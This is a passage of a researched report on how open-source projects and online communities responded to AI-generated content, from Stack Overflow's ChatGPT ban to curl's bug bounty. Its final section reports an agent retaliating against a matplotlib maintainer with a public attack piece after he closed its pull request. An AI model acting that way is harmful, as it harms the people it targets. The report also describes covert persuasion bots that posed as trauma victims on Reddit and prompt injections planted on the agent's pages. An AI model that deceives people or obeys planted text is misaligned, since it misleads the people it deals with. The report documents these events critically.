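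Lu had believed the group was allowed to send patches again while the last formal steps were being completed. The university's administration controlled those steps, and the researchers could not speed them up. Greg KH remembered giving no such permission and pointed out that many maintainers were still ignoring all mail from the university. Banning the whole university had produced quick results in April 2021, but it also meant individual researchers could not get the ban lifted by behaving well.

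The link between the April patches and the ban is very strong by the tests for causation. Kroah-Hartman announced the ban fifteen days after the patches, in the email discussion about them. The patches were the genuine output of a program, but an expert reviewer had mistaken them for sabotage.

### Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow's volunteers soon had to judge far more machine-made work. The site is a question-and-answer forum for programmers and the largest of more than 170 sites in the Stack Exchange network. A company owns the network, but volunteers do most of the moderating. Users vote on answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. Good answers earn their writers reputation points, which gradually unlock powers such as editing and deleting other people's posts. Each site's users also elect a few moderators with wider authority.

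OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a week Stack Overflow's moderators had banned answers written with it. In an announcement quoted in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, they said the main reason was that the answers had "a high rate of being incorrect" but usually looked good and were very easy to produce. Users had already posted thousands of them, and often only someone who knew the subject could tell that an answer was wrong, and only by reading it closely. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, this had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who normally maintained quality.

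The points system probably made things worse. Reputation was supposed to show that a person knew something, but for a while anyone could earn it by copying and pasting ChatGPT's answers. Many newcomers did this to collect reputation quickly, with hardly any checking, according to the interviews and forum posts that Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*.

The moderators chose a blanket ban because volunteers could no longer keep up with judging each answer on its merits. Users could face sanctions for posting ChatGPT's text even if the answer would otherwise have been acceptable. Enforcing the ban meant checking whether a machine had written an answer rather than whether the answer was right, which saved time only if authorship was easier to judge.

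Moderators on Stack Exchange sites deleted answers that they believed were machine-written and suspended some of the people who posted them. To identify these answers, they used detection software and their own judgement. Wu and colleagues found that moderators described relying mainly on rules of thumb and only a little on the software. The company came to doubt both the software and the moderators' judgement.

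### The moderators' strike

Soon after the first ban, the company let each site's volunteers decide their own policy on AI text. On 29 May 2023, it privately told moderators to stop acting against suspected AI posts the way they had been. It posted a public version the next day. Moderators complained that the two versions differed and that they were not allowed to reveal the private one. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company publicly asked for a "very strict standard of evidence" before any suspension. It argued that AI detectors were demonstrably inaccurate and that moderators' intuition was no substitute.

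The company's concern about false accusations was reasonable. Suppose that ChatGPT wrote 50 of every 1,000 answers, and that a detector catches all 50 but also flags one in ten of the human answers. Of the 145 answers it flags, people wrote 95. A moderator who trusted the detector would be wrong about roughly two in three flagged answers, even though it classifies about 90 percent of all answers correctly. Some of the people wrongly suspended would be newcomers posting their first answers.

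However, the company asked for better evidence without saying where moderators could get it. If neither software nor judgement counted, moderators had very little to rely on except a user's confession. They therefore called the policy "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content" in an open letter, which Gizmodo quoted in *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*.

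On 5 June the moderators went on strike. The next day, Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023) reported that 15 of 24 moderators were taking part and that volunteers had switched off SmokeDetector, a program they ran to catch spam. Ordinary users joined the strike and stopped asking, answering or voting. Spam and unreviewed posts piled up quickly, particularly on Stack Overflow, where the volume was highest. Moderators elected representatives to negotiate with the company, and the two sides reached an agreement on 2 August that gave the community more say in how the company makes policy.

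Wu and colleagues argue that AI set off the strike but was not its deepest cause. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 users, moderators and current or former staff. Many people brought up the company's removal of a well-known moderator, Monica, in 2019 without warning or a clear explanation. Others were angry that the company had stopped publishing its regular free copy of everything users had written. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI in 2015 would not have led to a strike.

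The interviews took place more than a year after the strike began, with people who had chosen to respond, so the interviewees may have given the older grievances more weight than they did at the time. Still, their account is close to the pattern Birkland describes, in which an event releases existing pressure. The strike is also weak evidence of how much the ban itself mattered to the moderators, because they were defending their right to make rules as well as this particular rule.

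Some contributors moved to Codidact, a volunteer-run alternative started after the 2019 episode, but it never replaced Stack Exchange. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

### What the bans changed on Stack Exchange

Each Stack Exchange community sets many of its own rules, and by April 2023, 18 of them had banned AI text. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of these bans by comparing 15 of the 18 communities with 85 that had no ban but were similar in age, number of questions, answer rate and other respects. The data run from ChatGPT's release to 8 April 2023.

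They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group with the ban. Suppose a cookery site bans AI text and its questions then fall from 100 a week to 95. If questions on similar sites without a ban fell from 100 to 85 over the same weeks, the cookery site has ten more a week than expected, and those ten are the estimated effect of the ban.

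This comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand. Ma and colleagues found that they mostly were, but the check typically covers only about five weeks because the bans came so soon after ChatGPT's release. Dropping the communities that had acted fastest did not change the results.

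On average, a ban raised the number of questions 13 percent above what the method predicted without one. The number of answers per question stayed the same, but a smaller share of questions received an accepted answer within eight hours, about the average time an accepted answer takes to appear on these sites.

This last effect is a decline of 3.3 percentage points, though Ma and colleagues describe it as a decline of 3.3 percent. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours was about 16.7 percent without a ban and about 13.4 percent with one, a fifth lower.

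Both effects came from communities outside science and technology, such as those on culture, the arts and everyday life. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a newer method, because the standard one can give misleading results when groups adopt a rule at different dates. These are the estimates from both, with an asterisk where the effect is statistically significant:

| Communities | Questions, standard method | Questions, newer method | Accepted within 8 hours, standard method | Accepted within 8 hours, newer method |
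|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +13%* | +7% | −3.3 points* | −2.3 points |
| Science and technology | +6% | 0% | −0.7 points | +3.8 points |
| All others | +22%* | +17%* | −6.7 points* | −11.4 points* |

The 13 percent figure is therefore rather uncertain, because the overall effect could easily be due to chance under the newer method. The result for communities outside science and technology holds up under both methods, but the numbers are small even there. A typical community in the sample received around 15 questions a week, so a 13 percent rise means about two more.

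The bans on AI answers led people to ask more questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that people who could have asked ChatGPT came to these sites for a human reply, and that the bans made them more confident of getting one. To test this, they had two people grade ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 earlier questions. The number of questions rose where ChatGPT's answers had been less reliable. Quick accepted answers became rarer where its answers had been good, presumably because contributors had been using it to reply faster. Outside science and technology, questions also became longer and more subjective after the bans, so harder questions may explain some of the delay.

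These are measures of activity and speed, but Stack Overflow's moderators had acted because answers were wrong and reviewers were exhausted. An accepted answer is one that satisfied the person who asked, who often can't tell whether it is correct. If askers had been quickly accepting confident but wrong AI answers, removing those answers would lower the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours. Part of the decline that Ma and colleagues treat as a harm could therefore be an intended effect of the ban. To find out, someone would have to grade the correctness of answers from before and after a ban.

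Wang and Zheng reached a different result in a 2024 working paper, *Can banning AI-generated content save user-generated Q&A platforms?* As Ma and colleagues summarise it, both questions and answers declined after the bans. Wang and Zheng argue that answering took more effort without AI, so people wrote fewer answers, and users who expected fewer answers then asked fewer questions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different communities. Stack Overflow dominates Wang and Zheng's data. Ma and colleagues, who found the more encouraging result, cannot have included Stack Overflow, the community with the most famous ban. The busiest community in their sample peaked at about 525 questions a week, while Stack Overflow was receiving thousands a day.

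Stack Overflow's ban is the hardest to study because it began within days of ChatGPT's release, just as programmers were discovering that they could ask ChatGPT their questions directly. Separating the ban's effect from ChatGPT's requires a comparison site whose users were equally tempted to leave, and no other site in the network had nearly as many programmers. Some of the decline that Wang and Zheng attribute to the ban may therefore be due to ChatGPT. On present evidence, a ban can probably bring a few more questions to a small community that values personal experience, but there is no good evidence that it did so for Stack Overflow.

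None of this shows how many people kept using AI in secret. Ma and colleagues did, however, run a detector over 230,000 answers, and it rated 3.6 percent of them as more than 90 percent likely to be machine-written. Before the bans, the share was about the same in communities that went on to adopt one and those that didn't. Afterwards it fell sharply in the first group, though not to zero, and rose slightly in the second.

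The researchers take this as a sign that the bans reduced AI text, and the bans probably did deter some people. But moderators were also deleting the AI answers they caught, and users had a new reason to disguise the rest. The detector was built to recognise text from ChatGPT and its predecessors, so it could miss answers that users had reworded or had asked ChatGPT to write in a less typical style.

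Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan's *Unraveling the Impact*, which compares Stack Overflow with Reddit, has the same difficulty. They found that the language of Stack Overflow's answers changed after the ban, which could mean that people had gone back to writing their own answers or had learned to edit ChatGPT's.

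## 2024 to January 2026: the first bans on AI-written code, and a secret experiment on Reddit

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT because its answers were already overwhelming the site's volunteers. The first open-source projects to refuse AI-written code gave broader reasons, and copyright was the only one they all cited.

### Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU

Gentoo is an operating system built around the Linux kernel. On 14 April 2024, its governing council voted unanimously to ban contributions created "with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools", according to Górny's *AI policy approved* (2024). The ban covers documentation as well as code, and it makes no exception for work that a person has checked.

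The council may revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool without "copyright, ethical and quality concerns". A model trained on other people's code may reproduce some of it without a licence. The ethical concerns include the energy and water that data centres consume and the help that AI gives to spammers. A model may also write code that looks correct but is wrong, and this is the only one of the three concerns that better models would address.

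The vote seems to have been routine. The motion came from an email discussion, and the council took it up right after an item about shared passwords, according to the official meeting summary (Gentoo, 2024).

A month later NetBSD, another free operating system, extended its existing rule against adding "tainted code". The rule already required developers to check the licence of any code they hadn't written themselves and to ask whoever wrote it whether any of it was copied. On 15 May 2024 Campbell (2024) announced, in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, that the output of language models was now "presumed to be tainted code". Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explained that the concern was licensing, because the models had learned from millions of lines of other people's code. Developers can't rely on a model's answer about whether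 it copied something.

QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, followed with a ban in June 2025. Its developers added a policy to the documentation of declining contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Anyone who sends QEMU a patch must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The developers who proposed the ban argued that nobody could credibly sign this for AI-written code while the law was unsettled. They thought the project might revisit the question in a few years.

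A ban with this purpose can partly work even if maintainers can't recognise AI-written code. The proposal was that QEMU should not "knowingly" accept such code, and a contributor who hides its origin has signed a false declaration. A ban meant to save reviewers' time doesn't help when a contributor hides the code's origin, because bad code still takes just as long to review.

Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reported that in May 2026, after eleven months rather than the expected few years, the QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini proposed allowing AI assistance, with disclosure, for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. According to a passage that grahamperrin quoted on the BSD Cafe forum, the reason was that the tools had improved and an absolute prohibition had "become harder to justify". QEMU also had a procedure for exceptions, in which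 Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, asked contributors to explain what they wanted to use AI for and to agree with the project on why they could credibly sign the certificate in that case. He conceded that this did not "solve the AI copyright problem".

A tool's quality doesn't affect who owns its output, so the legal argument alone would have kept the ban in place. The developers probably found it easy to be cautious while AI code was rarely usable, but harder once that meant rejecting good patches.

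None of the three projects cited a scandal as the reason for its rule. This counts against the view that projects ban AI because of incidents, though three projects are not many, and an official reason may leave out whatever prompted the discussion. At the least, a project could adopt a blanket ban without an incident, so a 2026 ban need not have followed one either. The three rules show little sign of copying. NetBSD's rule came soon after Gentoo's, but it developed from an older NetBSD clause, and the central sentences of the two rules share almost no wording.

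### The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview

In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested a few Linux reviewers without asking them. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team also tested people without asking them, this time members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The forum allowed AI-written comments only if the person posting them disclosed the AI.

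The researchers wanted to measure how well language models persuade people who don't know they are arguing with one. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the software generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Another language model compared the candidates in a tournament, and the winner was posted under one of the team's accounts after a random delay.

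The team assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the model saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the person's earlier posts.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

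According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the profiling model's instructions included the claim that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though they had done neither.

The accounts were hardly agents, because the software followed a fixed sequence and the researchers said they had reviewed every comment themselves. Such review makes the content harder to excuse. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. (The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reported more than 1,700 comments.) Jaidka and Ahmed found claims to a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnic background or an experience of trauma, in 657 of the archived comments (43 percent). The invented people included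 a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after finishing it. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, in a post preserved as the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). In a statement printed in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to go ahead "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

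The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop the researchers from publishing. One of them told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against impersonation. The forum was open to research and had taken part in several earlier studies. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people without their consent.

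The university investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it would not block publication of the results, because it considered the insights important and the risks, such as trauma, minimal. After the moderators went public, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly in future and consult the communities first.

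The committee had originally called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the rules.

As in the Minnesota case, a private complaint achieved little, and the researchers backed down soon after the matter became public. Reddit's ban on the accounts could have had little practical effect because the experiment was over. Most of the changes that followed were at the university, since the forum already had the rule it needed.

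The Reddit experiment is the clearest known case of people secretly breaking a disclosure rule, but only because the researchers told the moderators and the comments are available to read. Someone with a commercial or political motive would have had no reason to tell them, so the case doesn't show how many other hidden accounts there were. The rule failed because disclosure would have ruined the experiment. Only conscience or the fear of getting caught could have made the researchers comply, and they had decided that the research mattered more.

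### curl stops paying for security reports

Most slop came from people who made little effort to hide anything. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other products. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid just over $90,000 for reports of 81 such flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg.

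According to Stenberg, curl's security team received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025. About 20 percent were AI slop, and only about 5 percent described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours. That works out to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours per report, or between 30 and 240 for every real vulnerability. Some members may have had only three hours a week for curl.

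Asking the sender for clarification often made matters worse, because the answer came from a chatbot too. In a talk that LWN covered, Stenberg said maintainers were communicating with "a proxy for a bot".

In May 2025 curl tried requiring everyone who reported a flaw to state whether they had used AI. The team also instantly banned anyone whose report it judged to be slop, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2025) reproduced. The bans were easy to evade, since a newcomer could open another account. At that point Stenberg had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

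By the end of the year that had changed. All three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December had been found with AI tools, Stenberg reported in his weekly email (*Daniel's week*, December 13, 2025). But a week later he counted twelve new reports on HackerOne, the platform that handled the bounty, none of them a confirmed vulnerability (*Daniel's week*, December 20, 2025). People were now using AI to produce some of curl's best reports and many of its worst. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a January interview in which Stenberg said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

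Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg told the Swedish electronics site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the team had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems, but said it still values valid reports.

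Unlike a ban on AI, removing the bounty also takes away the incentive for people to send bad reports they wrote themselves, which Stenberg had seen more of too. The bounty had cost about $1,100 for each genuine flaw. If one chatbot-written report in a hundred were genuine, each attempt would have been worth about $11 on average to a sender who might have spent ten minutes on it, while curl's team spent hours. Without the bounty, reports earn nothing, so the team doesn't have to find out whether AI was involved, and reporters gain nothing by hiding it. If curl had banned AI instead and everyone had obeyed, it would not have heard about the three flaws from December, at least not from those reporters.

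Some highly skilled researchers who look for flaws for a living might now look elsewhere. Stenberg had expected that money might not be the only cause of the flood of slop, because many of the people who sent it sincerely believed they were helping.

### Better reports, and more of them

At first the decision seemed to have worked. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially" in late February. But curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so perhaps the senders hadn't found the new address. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. This happened to make it easier to judge the effect of ending payments, because only the move had been reversed.

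The slop did not come back, but reports in general arrived in greater numbers than before. In *Daniel's week*, March 13 (2026), Stenberg noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent of them identified real vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the share in 2024. Almost every report involved AI.

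Ending the bounty probably helped to keep the slop away, but the rise in quality most likely came from AI tools, which were improving in the same months, and from people who had learned to use them. Stenberg ran an informal poll, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. One project's decision to end its bounty can't explain a change across so many others.

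The better reports put even more pressure on the team. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, writes that by May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Maintainers can close a slop report with no further work, but for a real flaw they have to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, and publish a detailed advisory. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and for the first time his wife said she was worried about it.

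The team's next measure also required no judgement about AI. Throughout July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and no emergency came up, though it was too early to know whether attackers had found anything in the meantime. In late October, the project began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people could share the work. Stenberg attributed this change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports.

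Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November a scanning service from Anthropic, which curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so Anthropic's suggested fix would have created the flaw. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

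Some people still urged Stenberg to ignore anything that AI had helped to write. Stenberg replied that the slop had practically gone since the spring, and that refusing to look at real flaws would leave users exposed. In September, for example, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported a flaw that could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw curl had rated as high severity since 2023.

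### tldraw and Ghostty, January 2026

Two more projects tightened their rules in January 2026, while curl was ending its bug bounty. These changes, curl's decision and the three earlier bans all came before an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February.

The makers of tldraw, a digital whiteboard, decided to close all pull requests from outsiders automatically because of an influx of poor AI-written ones. But Steve Ruiz, who leads the project, wrote in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), "We already accept code written with AI." He was surprised at how many people approved of the closure. Much of the online discussion was about how to recognise AI code, which he thought missed the point. According to AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions, citing rise in low-quality AI code*, the closure was meant to last until GitHub gave projects better control over who could contribute,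 and outsiders could still report bugs and join discussions.

Ghostty is a terminal emulator, a window in which people type commands to a computer. On 22 January, Ghostty (2026) adopted an AI policy that let outsiders keep contributing if they disclosed any use of AI, worked only on problems that the maintainers had already accepted, and tested the result themselves. *The driver not the car* (1984commitlog) quotes the policy's warning that "bad AI drivers will be banned and ridiculed in public". A later version of Ghostty's *AI Policy* replaces this warning with a public list of denounced users, and exempts the maintainers because they have proved trustworthy.

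The founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, used AI himself. On most mornings he gave new bug reports to an AI agent for a first look, which was useful 10 to 20 percent of the time, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*.

The threat of ridicule also appears in curl's notice from the same month, which Tsai quotes: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public". One project may have taken the idea from the other, but a few shared words are weak evidence of that, because irritated maintainers could easily have thought of the same threat independently.

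The day after Ghostty adopted its policy, a reader commented that it was good but too long, because most of it would only fill up an AI agent's working memory. A member of the project replied that the policy was for humans to read.

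## February 2026: an agent attacks a matplotlib maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project already had a written AI policy. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the agent's pull request, and within hours the agent published an article attacking him by name. Shambaugh gave his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts on The Shamblog. The agent also kept a blog, and its operator later came forward and described how the agent worked.

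### Pull request 31132

The agent proposed a very small change. In three places, matplotlib combined lists of numbers with a function that interleaves them in memory. The agent replaced it with a method that copies each list in one piece, which is quicker but safe only when the lists have matching dimensions. According to the agent's own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), this cut the operation's time by 36 percent, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. A program would have to run the operation about 134,000 times to save one second.

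Shambaugh had found this improvement himself, measured it, described the solution and posted it as a "good first issue", a label for tasks easy enough for beginners. In the second of the four posts, he writes that this took longer than making the change would have. The agent opened a pull request for the issue. Its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, so Shambaugh closed the pull request with a note that the issue was for human contributors.

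Shambaugh considered this routine. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions and that maintainers were struggling to review them. Matplotlib therefore required a human in the loop for any new code who could show that they understood the change.

The agent responded by searching Shambaugh's past work with GitHub's command-line tool, and found at least seven performance improvements that the project had accepted. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. It linked to the post from the closed pull request, where it also commented, "Judge the code, not the coder" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Rathbun's account of the incident ends with a list of lessons that includes "Research is weaponizable". By that account, everything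 from the pull request to the "counterattack" took two hours.

### Judging the code or its author

The agent argued that a program runs just as fast whoever wrote it, so a project that cares about quality should look at the code. Shambaugh had closed the pull request without a technical review. The agent also complained that matplotlib had merged one of Shambaugh's improvements, which saved 25 percent, but refused one that saved 36 percent.

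The general point is a fair objection to any blanket ban, which would also have blocked reports of the flaws that Aisle's agent found in OpenSSL. The comparison of percentages is much weaker, because the percentages measure different pieces of code and the comparison leaves out why this task was still open.

Matplotlib's maintainers had left the task open so that somebody could learn from it. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, explained this on the pull request, and Shambaugh explained it at more length on his blog. An easy task lets a new programmer practice the whole process of proposing a change and responding to reviewers, with little at stake and a real result. If an agent does the task, the project gets the code, but no new programmer learns from it, and that learning was worth more than the code. Shambaugh thought such teaching was wasted on "ephemeral" agents. Even if an agent keeps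 notes, teaching it doesn't bring the project closer to having another maintainer.

Shambaugh also replied to the agent directly, writing that the project cared about trust, the burden on reviewers and the health of the community as well as speed. Matplotlib makes images for people to look at, so a person often has to judge whether a change has worked. He expected the policy to change as AI became more reliable, but he asked agents not to lobby for this. He wrote that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he didn't impose one because the situation was so new. He said the agent should first have asked for an explanation. In its own account, the agent described appealing to the other maintainers as something to consider after the attack.

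The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds. That might have worked, since the agent's main complaint was that nobody had reviewed its work. But maintainers would then have to fully review every agent's submission, and the policy existed to spare them that work.

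The agent soon apologised. The text of the apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), begins "I crossed a line" and then closely follows Shambaugh's reply. The agent gives review burden, community goals and trust as good reasons for a project's limits, and concludes that the right move is to ask for clarification. Because the agent may simply have adapted the latest text addressed to it, the apology is weak evidence of any lasting change.

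Particle.news reported in *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack* that maintainers had locked the discussion and that the agent had removed its article. Shambaugh, who wrote later and had more reason to check, says the article stayed up after the apology.

### How the story spread

The dispute went viral on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and general technology outlets picked it up, with reports such as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. One or two hours after it took off on Hacker News, somebody created a crypto coin called RATHBUN. A coin's creators can make money by selling while publicity keeps the price up. This gave the operator a possible motive for the attack, but Shambaugh thought it more likely that opportunistic strangers had created the coin.

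Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article with quotations Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocked AI crawlers, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible sentences instead. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the site withdrew the article. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations came from AI, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose.

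The agent's article persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its article rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is only his impression, but it is plausible, since few readers will look up the history of a pull request to check a blog post.

Readers commenting on The Shamblog reported that strangers had baited the agent by filling its GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. Strangers also tried many prompt injections, instructions planted in a text to take control of any model that reads it. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the affair, they often stopped partway. He attributed this to the companies' safety filters, while the readers thought Anthropic's chatbot had probably read the test phrase.

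The attention also made some of the evidence less reliable, because anything the agent wrote after the story went viral may have been a response to strangers. In one later comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh advised against putting much weight on that comment.

### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. In the fourth post on The Shamblog, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. It switched between models from several companies, and no single company could see everything it was doing. The switching also makes it hard to tell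 which model wrote the article.

The operator had the agent schedule nearly all its own work. At set times it checked GitHub for mentions of its name, looked for projects, wrote code, opened pull requests and answered comments. The operator also told it to blog often and to document its dealings on GitHub, because the operator preferred reading a blog to receiving messages. The operator's replies were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

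Like the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, Rathbun apparently kept returning for directions until its operator told it to stop.

Rathbun's personality file, SOUL.md, includes the line "Your a scientific programming God!" It also has instructions to hold strong opinions, to swear where it suits and, under the words "Don't stand down", to push back whenever the agent is right. Another rule in the file, "Don't be an asshole", ought to have prevented the article.

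If the operator's account is true, these instructions explain much of what happened. A scheduled check would have found Shambaugh's comment. The agent had orders to answer without asking and to write about its dealings on GitHub, and its personality file discouraged it from backing down. None of the instructions mentions attacking anyone. Shambaugh thought the most remarkable thing about the personality file was how ordinary it was, with none of the elaborate tricks used to get around a model's safety training. One of his readers pointed out that the only safeguard was a line in the same file, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

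It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and a line about free speech were added to the file. OpenClaw's standard version of the file encourages an agent to have opinions and to revise the file as it learns about itself, and Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Shambaugh thought the operator wrote the misspelled lines and the agent probably added others. But the file also instructs the agent to tell its user about any change, so an attentive operator should have heard about any changes it made.

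After the complaints began, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The agent ran for six more days after publishing the article, and the operator never explained why.

### Whether anyone ordered the attack

Shambaugh bases his description of the attack as autonomous partly on a record of the agent's activity. Robert Lehmann answered his public call for help and showed him how to extract the record from GitHub. According to the third post on The Shamblog, Rathbun worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared 8 hours after the start.

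No person keeps such hours, so the log is good evidence that a program was running the account. It is much weaker evidence that nobody was directing the program, because it covers only actions on GitHub and would not show a private message from the operator asking for the article.

In the fourth post, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an agent. Shambaugh was the target of the article, and he had called the attack autonomous before most of this evidence existed.

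Much of Shambaugh's evidence for autonomy concerns the writing. The agent produced two posts of around 1,000 words each, with research and obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have. The posts are full of AI writing habits and use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering style and curly apostrophes. This makes it very likely that a model wrote the article, but the operator could have asked it to.

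Only a few of Shambaugh's points help decide between those two cases. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble. The article stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was supervising the agent. The operator also came forward when they could easily have disappeared.

However, the operator is anonymous and had reason to play down any involvement. Nobody can confirm that the published personality file is the one the agent used. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not".

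Sceptics also had a recent precedent in Moltbook. 404 Media found a great deal of obviously human activity on the site, which had impressed many people as a society of machines. Shambaugh himself cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that people posing as bots accounted for 54 percent of activity there. 404 Media described Rathbun as an "alleged AI agent", and the AI Incident Database uses "allegedly" in the title of its page on the *matplotlib* episode.

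Readers of Shambaugh's blog raised some of the best objections. One thought the article's tone was too different from the agent's other posts, and suggested that the operator was playing a character through the agent and took its rejection personally. Shambaugh had argued that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites. Another reader replied that a user could get one without requesting a smear, by asking for an emotional response to discrimination.

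These objections leave open whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone. The full record of messages between the two would probably settle the question, but only the operator is likely to have it, since the agent ran on several companies' models.

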